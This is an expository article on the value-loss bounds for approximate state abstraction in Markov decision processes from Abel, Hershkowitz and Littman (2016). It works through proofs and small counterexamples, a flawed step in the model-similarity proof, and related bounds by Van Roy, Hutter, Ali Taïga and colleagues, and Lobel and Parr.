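# Value-loss bounds for approximate state abstraction in Markov decision processes (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016)

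## Merging similar states: the setting and the question

State abstraction simplifies a decision problem by treating several situations as one. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) asked how much an agent loses when it plans in the simplified problem and then follows that plan in the original one. They bound this loss for four ways of judging situations similar, and each bound falls to zero as the merged situations become identical.

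A smaller problem takes less computation to solve. Planning algorithms can find the best behaviour in time polynomial in the number of situations, and many learning algorithms need a number of trials that is also polynomial in that number. But the number of situations grows much faster than the number of variables that describe them. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a robot moves objects into a desired arrangement, and the number of situations it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of objects. Even a polynomial-time algorithm can then be far too slow. Merging situations directly reduces their number but loses some information.

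### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a problem in which an agent makes one decision after another. It has five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

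A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward that the agent collects by starting in s and following π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′)

In a finite MDP, at least one policy is optimal from every state. V* and Q* denote the values under such a policy, and V*(s) is the maximum of Q*(s, a) over the available actions. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q* value in each state, so computing Q* amounts to solving the MDP.

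Abel and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). They used γ = 0.95 in all their experiments, which makes this maximum 20. Any loss in value should be judged relative to that maximum.

Upworld, an example task in the paper, is a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move left, right or up. It receives a positive reward for every move that ends in the top row, where moving up leaves it in place, and no reward otherwise. If that reward is 1 and γ is 0.95, V* is 20 in the top row, because every move there earns the reward. From k rows below the top, the agent can first earn the reward on its kth move, so V* = 20 × 0.95^(k−1). In the bottom row, moving up is worth 13.27, while moving left or right delays the reward by one step and is worth 12.60. These values do not depend on the column,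 so all four squares in a row have the same optimal action values.

### Building the abstract MDP

The original problem is called the ground MDP. Building the smaller MDP starts with an aggregation function φ, which maps each ground state to an abstract state. The ground states that share an abstract state form a cell. In Upworld, the natural choice of φ keeps the row and discards the column, so the 40 ground states fall into 10 cells of four.

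The abstract MDP keeps the actions and the discount factor of the ground MDP, but it needs rewards and transitions of its own. Since the states in a cell may disagree about both, the construction averages them. It uses weights ω(g), which are non-negative and sum to 1 within each cell. For a cell c and an action a, the abstract reward is

R_A(c, a) = Σ_{g in c} ω(g) R(g, a)

and the abstract probability of moving from cell c to cell c′ is

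T_A(c, a, c′) = Σ_{g in c} ω(g) Σ_{g′ in c′} T(g, a, g′).

The inner sum is the probability of moving from a given ground state to any state in c′, and the outer sum averages this probability over the ground states in the cell.

The definition places no further restriction on the weights, so a single aggregation function is compatible with many abstract MDPs. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a problem of five states, 1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4, in which φ merges 2a with 2b. One action leads from 2a to 3 and from 2b to 4. The abstract probability that this action leads from the merged cell to 3 is therefore ω(2a), which may be anything from 0 to 1. The example also shows how merging states can break the Markov property. An observer who sees only cells cannot tell 2a from 2b, but the agent's earlier moves may carry information about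 which of the two it is in. The abstract MDP does not include that information, so in general it only approximates the ground MDP.

Solving the abstract MDP yields an optimal abstract policy, π_A*. To use it in the ground MDP, the agent looks up the cell of its current state and takes the action that π_A* assigns to that cell. This is the lifted policy, π_GA(s) = π_A*(φ(s)), and it necessarily gives every state in a cell the same action. The value loss at a ground state s is

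V*(s) − V^π_GA(s),

where both terms refer to the ground MDP, with its true rewards and transitions. Abel and colleagues distinguish this from the quantity that Norm Ferns and others had bounded in earlier work on measures of state similarity, namely the gap between the value of a ground state and the value of its abstract state. A small gap of that kind means that the abstract MDP predicts values well. The value loss measures how well the agent actually does.

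In Upworld the loss is zero. Moving up leads from each row to the next and moving sideways stays within the row, so whatever the weights, the abstract MDP is a column of 10 states whose optimal policy is to go up. The reduction in states grows with the width of the grid, because a version 1,000 squares wide would still need only 10 abstract states.

Merging states with different optimal actions causes a loss. Suppose that a cell contains two states, x and y, and that any action in either state ends the task with no further reward. In x, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0.9. In y, action a gives 0.8 and action b gives 1. With equal weights, the abstract rewards are 0.9 for a and 0.95 for b, so the lifted policy takes b in both states and loses 0.1 in x. If x instead has a weight of 0.8, the abstract rewards are 0.96 for a and 0.92 for b, so the lifted policy takes a in both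 states and loses 0.2 in y. Because the weights determine both the size of the loss and the state in which it occurs, a bound that holds for any weights must cover the worst case.

### Exact abstraction

Before 2016, the main theoretical account of when merging states is harmless was *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006). It sorts earlier methods into five types by what two states must have in common to be merged. The table lists them from the finest type, which permits the fewest merges, to the coarsest.

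| Type | What merged states must share | Lifted policy always optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards, and probabilities of moving into each cell, for every action | Yes |
| Qπ | Action values under every policy | Yes |
| Q* | Optimal action values | Yes |
| a* | An optimal action and its value | Yes |
| π* | An optimal action | No |

An aggregation function of one type also satisfies the conditions of every type below it. (The first type implies the second only for policies that take the same action in merged states, because a policy that takes different actions in two merged states can also give different values to the states leading to them.) The model condition implies bisimulation, a notion of behavioural equivalence, but bisimulation does not imply the model condition and therefore allows coarser merging. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret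 bounds* makes this distinction, whereas much of the literature treats the model type as an instance of bisimulation.

Merging states that share an optimal action, as the π* type does, can lead to a suboptimal choice in another state. For example, suppose action a is best in two states, u and v, giving a reward of 0.1 in u and 1 in v, while b gives no reward in either. Both actions then end the task. From a third state s, action a gives no reward and leads to v, whereas b gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to u. With γ = 0.95, going to v is worth 0.95 and going to u is worth 0.195. If u and v share a cell, both actions in s lead to the same abstract state. Because of its immediate reward of 0.1, b is therefore better in the abstract MDP, whatever the weights, and the agent loses 0.755. The a* type rules out this merge because u and v have different optimal values.

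In this example the optimal policy takes action a in every state, so it can be expressed in terms of cells, but planning in the abstract MDP fails to find it. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, drew the same distinction for learning. Merging states by optimal action guarantees that an agent can represent an optimal policy, but an agent that applies the merge naively may no longer be able to learn one.

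A grid task in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) illustrates how much the coarser types can reduce the number of states. Each state has two position variables, X and Y, and a colour and a counter that each take d values. The Q* type needs the colour and both positions, the a* type needs only the positions, and the π* type needs only X. The number of states therefore falls from order d² to order d under Q*, and to a number independent of d under a* and π*. But planning with X alone produces a suboptimal policy, so a* is the coarsest of the three types that is still safe for planning.

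Exact types have two practical weaknesses. The first is that states seldom agree exactly. In a randomly generated MDP of 100 states that Abel and colleagues tested, no two states had identical optimal action values, so exact merging did not reduce the number of states. The second is that checking whether two states have the same optimal action values requires those values, and an agent that has them has already solved the problem that merging was meant to simplify. The model type avoids this second weakness because its conditions concern only rewards and transitions, but it is also the finest of the five, and Walsh and colleagues observe that value-based types often compress more. They justify the computation needed to find value-based types by reusing the results. Their algorithm solves a sample of source problems, identifies the variables that matter, and ignores the others in new problems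 of the same family. This justification does not apply when there is only one MDP to solve.

### From equality to similarity

Abel and colleagues replace equality with a tolerance ε. For a quantity f(s, a), such as the optimal action value, two states may share a cell only if f differs between them by at most ε for every action. States that meet this condition need not be merged, and sometimes they cannot all be, because similarity within a tolerance is not transitive. If three states have values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the middle state can share a cell with either neighbour, but all three cannot be merged. A given ε is therefore compatible with many aggregation functions, including the trivial one that merges nothing.

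The paper considers four tests of similarity:

- The optimal action values of the two states are close.
- Their rewards are close, and so are their probabilities of moving into each cell.
- Their Boltzmann distributions over actions are close. This distribution raises e to the power of each optimal action value and divides by the total over all actions.
- Their multinomial distributions over actions are close. Here each action's share is its optimal action value divided by the total.

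The first two relax the Q* and model types of Li and colleagues. The other two compare proportions and need an additional assumption about how much the totals can differ between merged states.

For all four, the general theorem has the same form. At every ground state s,

V*(s) − V^π_GA(s) ≤ 2εη,

where η depends on the test. The inequality holds for any weights. When ε is 0 the right-hand side is 0, which recovers the earlier finding that exact merging of the Q* and model types costs nothing. At the other extreme, once 2εη reaches 1/(1−γ) the bound is vacuous, because no policy can lose more than the largest value possible. The useful range lies in between, and its width depends on the size of η.

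Relaxing the tests addresses the first weakness of exact abstraction by letting nearly identical states merge. It is less clear how far this addresses the circularity. Abel and colleagues argue that a planning or learning algorithm could acquire the sort of knowledge that approximate tests need without fully solving the MDP. This is plausible for the test on rewards and transitions, but the other three tests use the true optimal action values, and the theorem does not provide a way to estimate these with little computation. In their experiments, Abel and colleagues solved each MDP before merging its states.

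The theorem exists in two versions. In the paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016, Abel and colleagues state only that the loss is "bounded polynomially" in ε, although the supporting lemmas give constants. They prove the bounds for action values and for models, and sketch the proofs for the two tests on proportions. In the expanded version of January 2017, they state the constants in the theorem itself and write out the algebra for the Boltzmann test, but still give the multinomial test a single sentence. They revise the multinomial bound, which in 2016 included a term that did not shrink with ε. They also add Upworld and acknowledge that Marcus Hutter had obtained the bound for similar optimal action values by a different proof.

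## The bound for states with similar optimal action values

The test on optimal action values carries the rest of the theory, because Abel and colleagues derive their other three bounds from it. Lemma 1 of the paper states that if the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε, then at every ground state s

V*(s) − V^π_GA(s) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)²,

whatever the weights. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because small errors in the abstract MDP accumulate as it looks further ahead. The other arises because the agent may act on those errors at every step.

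### Deriving the bound in three steps

**Step 1: the abstract action values are nearly right.** Let Q_A and V_A be the optimal action values and state values of the abstract MDP, and let e be the largest difference between Q*(s, a) and Q_A(φ(s), a) over all states and actions. From the definitions of the abstract rewards and transitions,

Q_A(c, a) = Σ_{g in c} ω(g) [R(g, a) + γ Σ_g′ T(g, a, g′) V_A(φ(g′))].

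Now replace each V_A(φ(g′)) with the true value V*(g′). A state's value is its highest action value, and if no action value is off by more than e, the highest is not off by more than e either. The replacement therefore changes the right-hand side by at most γe. It also turns each bracket into Q*(g, a), so Q_A(c, a) lies within γe of the weighted average of Q*(g, a) over the cell. That average lies within ε of Q*(s, a) for any state s in the cell, because all the values in it do. Hence

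e ≤ ε + γe, and so e ≤ ε/(1−γ).

This argument comes from Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*. Abel and colleagues instead use induction on T, for a process that follows the abstract MDP for T steps and the ground MDP from then on. Each extra abstract step multiplies the existing error by γ and adds at most ε, so the error is at most ε(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which tends to ε/(1−γ) as T grows. Their T = 1 case mistakenly concludes with ε + γε instead of the required ε. The averaging argument above gives ε directly, so the proof is still valid.

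**Step 2: the abstract choice is nearly optimal for one step.** Let a* be the best action in s, and let a_A be the action that the abstract MDP recommends for the cell c that contains s. Then

V*(s) = Q*(s, a*) ≤ Q_A(c, a*) + e ≤ Q_A(c, a_A) + e ≤ Q*(s, a_A) + 2e.

The middle inequality holds because a_A has the highest abstract value. The error counts twice because the abstract value may be too low for the best action and too high for a_A. Taking a_A once and then acting optimally therefore loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in value. If the best action's value in every state exceeds that of every other action by more than 2ε/(1−γ), the lifted policy is optimal.

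**Step 3: the agent repeats the choice at every step.** Let L be the largest value loss at any ground state. The lifted action costs at most 2ε/(1−γ) if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In fact the agent keeps following the lifted policy, so it may lose up to L more from the next state onwards, which is worth γL now. Hence

L ≤ 2ε/(1−γ) + γL, and so L ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)².

Abel and colleagues again prove this bound by induction, using an agent that follows the lifted policy for t steps and then switches to the optimal policy.

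None of the three steps assumes that the agent's movement between cells is Markov, so the bound holds even when it is not.

### When the bound is vacuous

The bound reaches the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), when ε = (1−γ)/2, and is vacuous for any ε at or above that threshold. At γ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.025. The last column of the table gives the tolerance that guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible value.

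| γ | Largest value | Bound | Vacuous from ε = | ε for a loss of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 200ε | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 800ε | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

As γ approaches 1, the threshold shrinks while the range of values grows, so the largest useful tolerance falls from 0.5% of the range at γ = 0.9 to 0.125% at 0.95 and 0.005% at 0.99. For an agent that plans far ahead, the lemma gives a useful guarantee only when merged states have almost identical optimal action values.

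The actual loss can be far below the bound. In Upworld, the two bottom rows are the most similar pair, but their optimal action values still differ by up to 0.70. Merging them requires a tolerance of 0.70, which gives a bound of about 560. With equal weights, however, the loss is zero, because moving up is still the best action in the merged cell. It sometimes leads to the next row, while moving sideways never does.

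### A problem that nearly attains the bound

A six-state problem, which is not from the paper and can be checked by hand, shows that a better proof could not give a much smaller bound, although Upworld might suggest otherwise. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. There are three cells, Y = {d, y}, X = {x0, x1} and Z = {z0, z1}. The two actions, "go" and "stay", differ only in Y.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
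|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | go | 0 | x0 | 0 |
| d | stay | −0.19 | d | −0.19 |
| y | go | −0.01 | x0 | −0.01 |
| y | stay | −0.18 | z0 | −0.18 |
| x0 | either | 0 | x0 | 0 |
| x1 | either | −0.01 | x0 | −0.01 |
| z0 | either | 0 | z0 | 0 |
| z1 | either | +0.01 | z0 | +0.01 |

Within each cell, the optimal action values differ by exactly 0.01 for both actions, so the aggregation function passes the test.

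Now put all the weight on y, x1 and z1, as the definition of the weights permits. In the ground MDP, x1 incurs its penalty of 0.01 once and then leads to x0, where nothing further happens. But x0 is in the same cell, so in the abstract MDP the agent stays in X and incurs the penalty at every step. The abstract value of X is therefore −0.01/(1−0.9) = −0.10. For the same reason, the one-off gain in z1 becomes a permanent income, and the abstract value of Z is +0.10. The two actions in Y then have these abstract values:

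- "Go" is worth −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.10) = −0.10.
- "Stay" is worth −0.18 + 0.9 × 0.10 = −0.09.

The optimal action in the abstract MDP is "stay". An agent in d that keeps taking this action never reaches Z, because "stay" in d leads back to d. It incurs a penalty of 0.19 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.19/(1−0.9) = 1.9, whereas "go" would have incurred no penalty. The loss is therefore 1.9, just under the bound of 2 × 0.01/0.1² = 2.0.

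Each step of the proof is tight or nearly tight here. In state d, the abstract MDP undervalues "go" by 0.10 and overvalues "stay" by 0.10, the largest error that step 1 allows. One wrong choice reduces value by 0.19, and the maximum in step 2 is 0.20. The agent then returns to d and repeats this choice forever, which is the worst case in step 3.

The example uses negative rewards only for convenience. Adding 0.19 to every reward puts them all between 0 and 1 and raises every value by 1.9, so actions compare as before. The optimal value of d becomes 1.9 and its value under the lifted policy becomes 0, so the agent loses everything it could have earned from d.

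The remaining gap between 1.9 and 2.0 can be made arbitrarily small. Let the penalty for staying in d be κ instead of 0.19, and let the reward for staying in y be −κ + ε. Whenever κ is below 2ε/(1−γ), "stay" is optimal in the abstract MDP and the loss is κ/(1−γ). As κ approaches 2ε/(1−γ), the loss approaches 2ε/(1−γ)². The same construction works for other discount factors, provided that ε is small enough for the shifted rewards to fit between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, ε can be as large as about 0.0244, which covers almost the whole range in which the bound is not vacuous. Improving the constant in Lemma 1 therefore requires further assumptions about the weights or the problem.

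Abel's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeats the lemma with the same three-part proof but multiplies the bound by the largest reward. The proof does not produce this factor. It makes no difference when the largest reward is 1, but it can make the bound false on other reward scales. In the example, the largest shifted reward is 0.20, so the factor would reduce the bound to 0.4, below the actual loss of 1.9.

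### How much the weights matter

With equal weights, the same six states cause no loss. The abstract value of "go" is then −0.05 and that of "stay" is −0.185, so the agent in d correctly goes to x0. In general, knowing the weights makes step 1 tighter. A state's own term in the average contributes no error, so the average lies within (1−ω(s))ε of Q*(s, a). If every cell has at most n states with equal weights, the bound falls to (1−1/n) times its original size. This halves the bound for cells of two states but barely lowers it for large cells.

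Equal weights therefore do not prevent this loss in general. Suppose each cell of the example contains 37 copies of y, x1 or z1 alongside the single d, x0 or z0. Equal weights then put 37/38 of the total on the copies, which is just enough to make "stay" optimal in the abstract MDP again. The loss in d is 1.9, as before.

An agent that learns the abstract MDP from experience estimates the reward for an action in a cell by averaging over the occasions on which it took that action there. The weight of each state therefore depends on how often the agent took the action in that state, so the weights can differ from one action to another. The weights that Abel and colleagues define do not depend on the action, and for this reason *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) describes them as not learnable. The bound still holds when each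 action has its own weights, because Step 1 deals with each action separately.

Majeed and Hutter also extend the result to merging state-action pairs. Their example is a grid that is nearly symmetric about its diagonal, where an action on one side corresponds to its mirror image on the other. Merging the corresponding pairs roughly halves the number of states. If merged pairs have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss is at most 4ε/(1−γ)², which is twice the bound for merging states alone. This bound also holds for any weights.

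### Earlier bounds of the same form

Van Roy (2006) had already proved a bound of almost the same size in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, for agents that minimise costs and assign a single value to all the states in a cell. Restated in terms of rewards and tolerances, his theorem implies that if the optimal state values V* in each cell differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ)². This is γ times the bound in Lemma 1, and the condition is weaker, because states with similar optimal action values always have similar optimal state values.

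The two results concern different policies, however. Van Roy's agent looks one step ahead in the ground model, evaluating each action from its true reward and transition probabilities and the approximate values of the cells it may lead to. The agent therefore needs the ground model while it acts, but it can choose different actions in two states of the same cell, which a lifted policy cannot do. In the six-state example, looking ahead prevents the mistake. With all the weight on y, x1 and z1, Van Roy's method gives the cells the same values as the abstract MDP does. From d, "go" is then worth 0 + 0.9 × (−0.10) = −0.09 and "stay" is worth −0.19 + 0.9 × (−0.09) = −0.271, so the agent chooses "go".

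One-step lookahead does fail on other problems. The six-state problem is closely modelled on the example Van Roy used to prove that his bound is sharp even with equal weights. In that example, only one state offers a choice, between moving to a second state with zero reward and staying put with a negative reward. Each of these two states shares a cell with many others that give a one-off negative or positive reward. Averaging makes the one-off rewards look permanent, so the agent stays where it is and receives the negative reward.

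Van Roy also bounded the loss for a better choice of weights, in which each state's weight matches the proportion of time that the agent spends there in the long run under the policy that those weights produce. The average loss, taken over the same long-run distribution, is then at most γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.19, compared with 7.6 for arbitrary weights. The first figure bounds an average and the second bounds the loss in the worst state, but Van Roy showed that this distinction disappears as γ approaches 1 if every state can be reached from every other. The six-state example suggests why such weights help. An agent leaves y, x1 and z1 after one step and never returns, so these states get no weight. With all the weight on d, x0 and z0, the abstract MDP describes those three states exactly, and its optimal policy chooses "go".

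The definition is circular because the policy depends on the weights and the weights depend on the policy. Suitable weights may not exist, although Van Roy showed that they do if the agent keeps trying every action some of the time. Even then, he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find them. Temporal-difference learning, which adjusts value estimates as the agent moves through the problem, finds such weights if it converges, but it may not converge. Van Roy's theorem also does not cover lifted policies, so it does not directly improve Lemma 1.

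The closest predecessor of Lemma 1 is a theorem by Hutter, which Abel and colleagues acknowledge. They cite it as Theorem 8, but it is Theorem 7 in the July 2014 version of his paper. The theorem bounds the error in the abstract values by ε/(1−γ) and the loss of the lifted policy by 2ε/(1−γ)². Hutter merges whole histories of observations, rewards and actions, does not assume that the environment is Markov, and lets the weights depend on the action. An MDP with fixed weights is a special case, so Lemma 1 follows from his theorem.

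One of his examples illustrates this generality. A process has four states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and φ keeps only the second digit. From 00 the process moves to a state ending in 0 with probability 0.5, and from 10 it never does. A test on transition probabilities would therefore keep these two states apart unless its tolerance were at least 0.5. But the difference in rewards exactly offsets the difference in transitions, so both states have the value γ/(1−γ²), or about 4.74 at γ = 0.9. States 01 and 11 also have equal optimal values, so the test on optimal action values merges the four states into two with no loss of value.

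Hutter's method does not extend as easily to merging by state values. He considered merging states that share an optimal action and have optimal values within ε of each other. He bounded the error in the abstract state values by 3ε/(1−γ)², but left open whether the loss of the lifted policy has a similar bound. Majeed and Hutter later reported that a lifted policy can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one when states are merged by value. If the policy will be lifted, it is thus much safer to merge states with similar values for every action than states with similar values for the best action alone.

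The approach also extends to games, but with a looser bound. In *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*, Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2024) consider two players with opposed interests who both use strategies computed in a merged game. They show that the duality gap, which measures how far the strategies are from equilibrium, is at most 12ε/(1−γ)³. At γ = 0.95, this bound is vacuous once ε reaches about 0.0002.

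The inequality in Lemma 1 was therefore not new in 2016. Abel and colleagues contributed a self-contained proof for ordinary MDPs and, more importantly, a way to use the result. They argue that states which pass any of the other three tests also have similar optimal action values, within some larger tolerance, and substitute that tolerance into the lemma. The proof of each remaining bound therefore depends on calculating the tolerance correctly.

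## The bounds for similar models and similar action-value proportions

Under the test on models, two states may share a cell if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most ε and so do their probabilities of moving into each cell. The second condition refers to the cells themselves, so it applies to an aggregation function as a whole and not to a pair of states in isolation. For any function that meets both conditions, Lemma 2 of Abel and colleagues states that

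V*(s) − V^π_GA(s) ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S|−1))/(1−γ)³,

where |S| is the number of ground states. This inequality is true, but the proof contains a false step. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, a paper mainly about how agents explore, reported a problem with the proof and proved a smaller bound. Abel later acknowledged the mistake and adopted their bound.

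### The false step

The original proof tries to show that states with similar models also have similar optimal action values, and then applies Lemma 1. Let B be the largest difference in optimal action value between two states of the same cell. For the pair s1, s2 and the action a with the largest difference, the definition of action values gives

B ≤ ε + γ |Σ_c Σ_{s′ in c} [T(s1, a, s′) − T(s2, a, s′)] V*(s′)|.

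The next line of the proof replaces every V*(s′) with the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), and takes it outside the sum. What remains for each cell is the difference between the two probabilities of entering it, which is at most ε. There are at most |S| cells, so the proof concludes that

B ≤ ε + γ|S|ε/(1−γ) = ε(1 + γ(|S|−1))/(1−γ).

This would be correct if all the states in a cell had the same optimal value. In general they do not, and two states can have the same probability of moving to a cell but lead to different states within it. Ali Taïga and colleagues do not specify which problem they found, but it is probably this one, because the conclusion about B fails in a very small example.

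Let γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, and suppose there is only one action. State G gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its value is 20. State s1 gives no reward, leads to G with probability 0.001 and otherwise leads back to itself. State s2 gives no reward and always leads back to itself. The test allows s1 and s2 to share a cell, because their probabilities of entering each cell differ by exactly 0.001. The value of s2 is 0, and that of s1 is

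0.95 × 0.001 × 20 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.999) = 0.373.

According to the proof, the two values differ by at most 0.0029/0.05 = 0.058, but the actual difference is more than six times that bound. Both states nearly always return to their shared cell, but s1 returns to a state that may still lead to G, whereas s2 returns to one that never will. The small difference in probability therefore recurs at every step.

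The example does not contradict Lemma 2, since an agent with only one action cannot choose wrongly. But correcting the false step alone would not repair the proof. Allowing for different values within a cell adds γB to the right-hand side, which raises the bound on B to ε(1 + γ(|S_A|−1))/(1−γ)², where |S_A| is the number of cells. Applying Lemma 1 with this bound as the tolerance would put (1−γ)⁴ in the denominator of the final bound.

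### The corrected bound

Ali Taïga and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing the ground and abstract MDPs directly. Let e again be the largest difference between Q*(s, a) and Q_A(φ(s), a). Three things contribute to it:

- The rewards differ by at most ε, because the abstract reward is an average of rewards that lie within ε of each other.
- The probabilities of entering each cell also differ by at most ε. Each difference is multiplied by the abstract value of that cell, which is at most 1/(1−γ), so together they contribute at most γ|S_A|ε/(1−γ).
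- The values of the next states differ by at most e, which contributes at most γe.

Hence e ≤ ε + γ|S_A|ε/(1−γ) + γe, and so

e ≤ ε(1 + γ(|S_A|−1))/(1−γ)².

The calculation now multiplies the differences in probability by abstract values. Each cell has only one abstract value, so it no longer matters where in the cell the agent arrives.

The same calculation works for the lifted policy. Its value in the ground MDP differs from its value in the abstract MDP by no more than the same amount. In the abstract MDP this policy is optimal, so its value there is V_A. Both V*(s) and V^π_GA(s) therefore lie close to V_A(φ(s)), and adding the two errors gives Lemma 4 of Ali Taïga and colleagues:

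V*(s) − V^π_GA(s) ≤ 2ε(1 + γ(|S_A|−1))/(1−γ)².

This bound is smaller than the original by a factor of at least 1/(1−γ), and it depends on the number of cells instead of the number of ground states. Lemma 2 follows from it. For a problem the size of Upworld, with 40 states in 10 cells and γ = 0.95, the original bound becomes vacuous when ε reaches 0.000033, and the corrected bound when ε reaches 0.0026, which is about 80 times as large.

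This shortcut does not work for similar optimal action values, because their similarity does not constrain the values of suboptimal policies, and the lifted policy may be suboptimal. In the six-state problem that nearly attains the bound in Lemma 1, the lifted policy has value −0.09 in the abstract MDP but −1.9 in state d of the ground MDP. The test for similar models would not merge d with y at any tolerance below 1, because "stay" leads from d back to its own cell and from y to a different one.

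*An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, h, and separate tolerances ε_R for rewards and ε_T for transitions. The optimal values of the two MDPs then differ by at most hε_R + ½h(h−1)ε_T|S_A|. A reward error affects the value only once, but a transition error can affect all later rewards, so its contribution to the bound grows with the square of h. In discounted problems, 1/(1−γ) corresponds to h.

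### How close the corrected bound is to the worst case

The second half of this argument is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how far a policy's value can differ between two MDPs with the same states and actions. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward, and let ε_T be the largest total difference in transition probabilities, summed over all next states. The original lemma bounds the difference in value by

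ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), replaced this with

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)),

and proved that no smaller bound holds in general. The older proof adds a new error in probability at every step, and these errors can eventually add up to more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so the new bound never exceeds the largest possible value. The three-state example attains it: with ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.002 the bound is 0.373, exactly the difference between s1 and s2.

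Lobel and Parr also note that planning in the wrong model loses at most twice this amount. Their result requires both MDPs to have the same states, but we can easily adapt it to state abstraction. We give every ground state the rewards and the probabilities of entering each cell that its cell has in the abstract MDP, and divide the probability of entering a cell among that cell's states in the same proportions as in the ground MDP. The resulting MDP has the same optimal values as the abstract one, and its transition probabilities differ from the true ones by at most |S_A|ε in total. The table compares the two bounds on the value loss for γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, where the largest possible value is 20.

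| Cells | Ali Taïga and colleagues | Lobel and Parr, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7.64 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 76.0 | 19.5 |

Both bounds grow with the number of cells because the test limits each cell's difference separately, so many small differences can add up. A test that limited the total difference would remove this dependence.

Losses near the limit can occur. Ali Taïga and colleagues construct a three-state problem with equal weights in which the loss is ε/(1−γ), or 0.02 at these settings. The loss can be larger if the weights can be chosen freely. One such case uses two copies of the merged pair from the earlier example, {x1, x2} and {y1, y2}, where only x1 and y1 can reach G. From a start state, "left" gives a reward of 0.354 and leads to x1, while "right" gives nothing and leads to y2. All the weight is on x2 and y1. In the abstract MDP, "left" is worth 0.3540 and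 "right" is worth 0.95 × 0.3729 = 0.3543, so the agent goes right and receives nothing, although going left would have been worth 0.708.

Lobel and Parr's result limits the loss in this problem to 0.746, and the example's loss is within about 5% of that limit. For small ε, the same construction gives a loss of about 2γ²ε/(1−γ)². A proof that holds for all weights therefore cannot remove the factor 1/(1−γ)², although it can improve the constant multiplying it.

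### What the reviewers noticed

The third ICML reviewer proposed a bound of the corrected size before the paper appeared. The reviewer wrote, in a review that is now public, that earlier work on bisimulation metrics easily yields a bound of 2ε(1 + γ|S|)/(1−γ)², but gave no derivation. This bound is correct, because it is slightly larger than the one that Ali Taïga and colleagues later proved. None of the three reviewers pointed out the false step, and Abel and colleagues kept the cubed denominator in both the 2016 and 2017 versions.

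The work that the reviewer had in mind is by Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They replace the yes-or-no question of whether two states are bisimilar with a distance between them, which is zero exactly when they are. With one natural choice of weights, the distance is

d(s, s′) = max_a [(1−γ)|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γK(s, s′, a)].

K is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and K is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance d between the two states. The distances d and K are defined in terms of each other, but recalculating them repeatedly from d = 0 converges to a solution.

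With these weights, optimal values differ by at most d(s, s′)/(1−γ). The distance accounts for what the original proof of Lemma 2 left out, because moving probability between two states of the same cell still increases the distance. In the three-state example, the distance between s1 and s2 is 0.0186, and dividing it by 1−γ = 0.05 gives 0.373, the correct difference in optimal value.

This accuracy requires a lot of computation. Ferns and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states, compared with the third power for finding exactly bisimilar states. The test on models is cruder but easier to check once the cells are known.

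Bisimulation metrics also compare each action only with itself, so they can separate the mirror-image states in Majeed and Hutter's grid. A homomorphism between MDPs can match the corresponding actions, and an approximate homomorphism allows small differences between the matched pairs. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008) defines a distance on this basis and proves that it bounds differences in optimal value more tightly than bisimulation metrics do.

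### Similar proportions

The remaining two tests compare each action's share of a total. The total is the sum of Q* over all actions in the multinomial test and the sum of e^(Q*) in the Boltzmann test. In both tests, merged states may differ by at most ε in any action's share. Many agents explore by choosing actions with Boltzmann probabilities, and such an agent would behave similarly in two states that pass the Boltzmann test.

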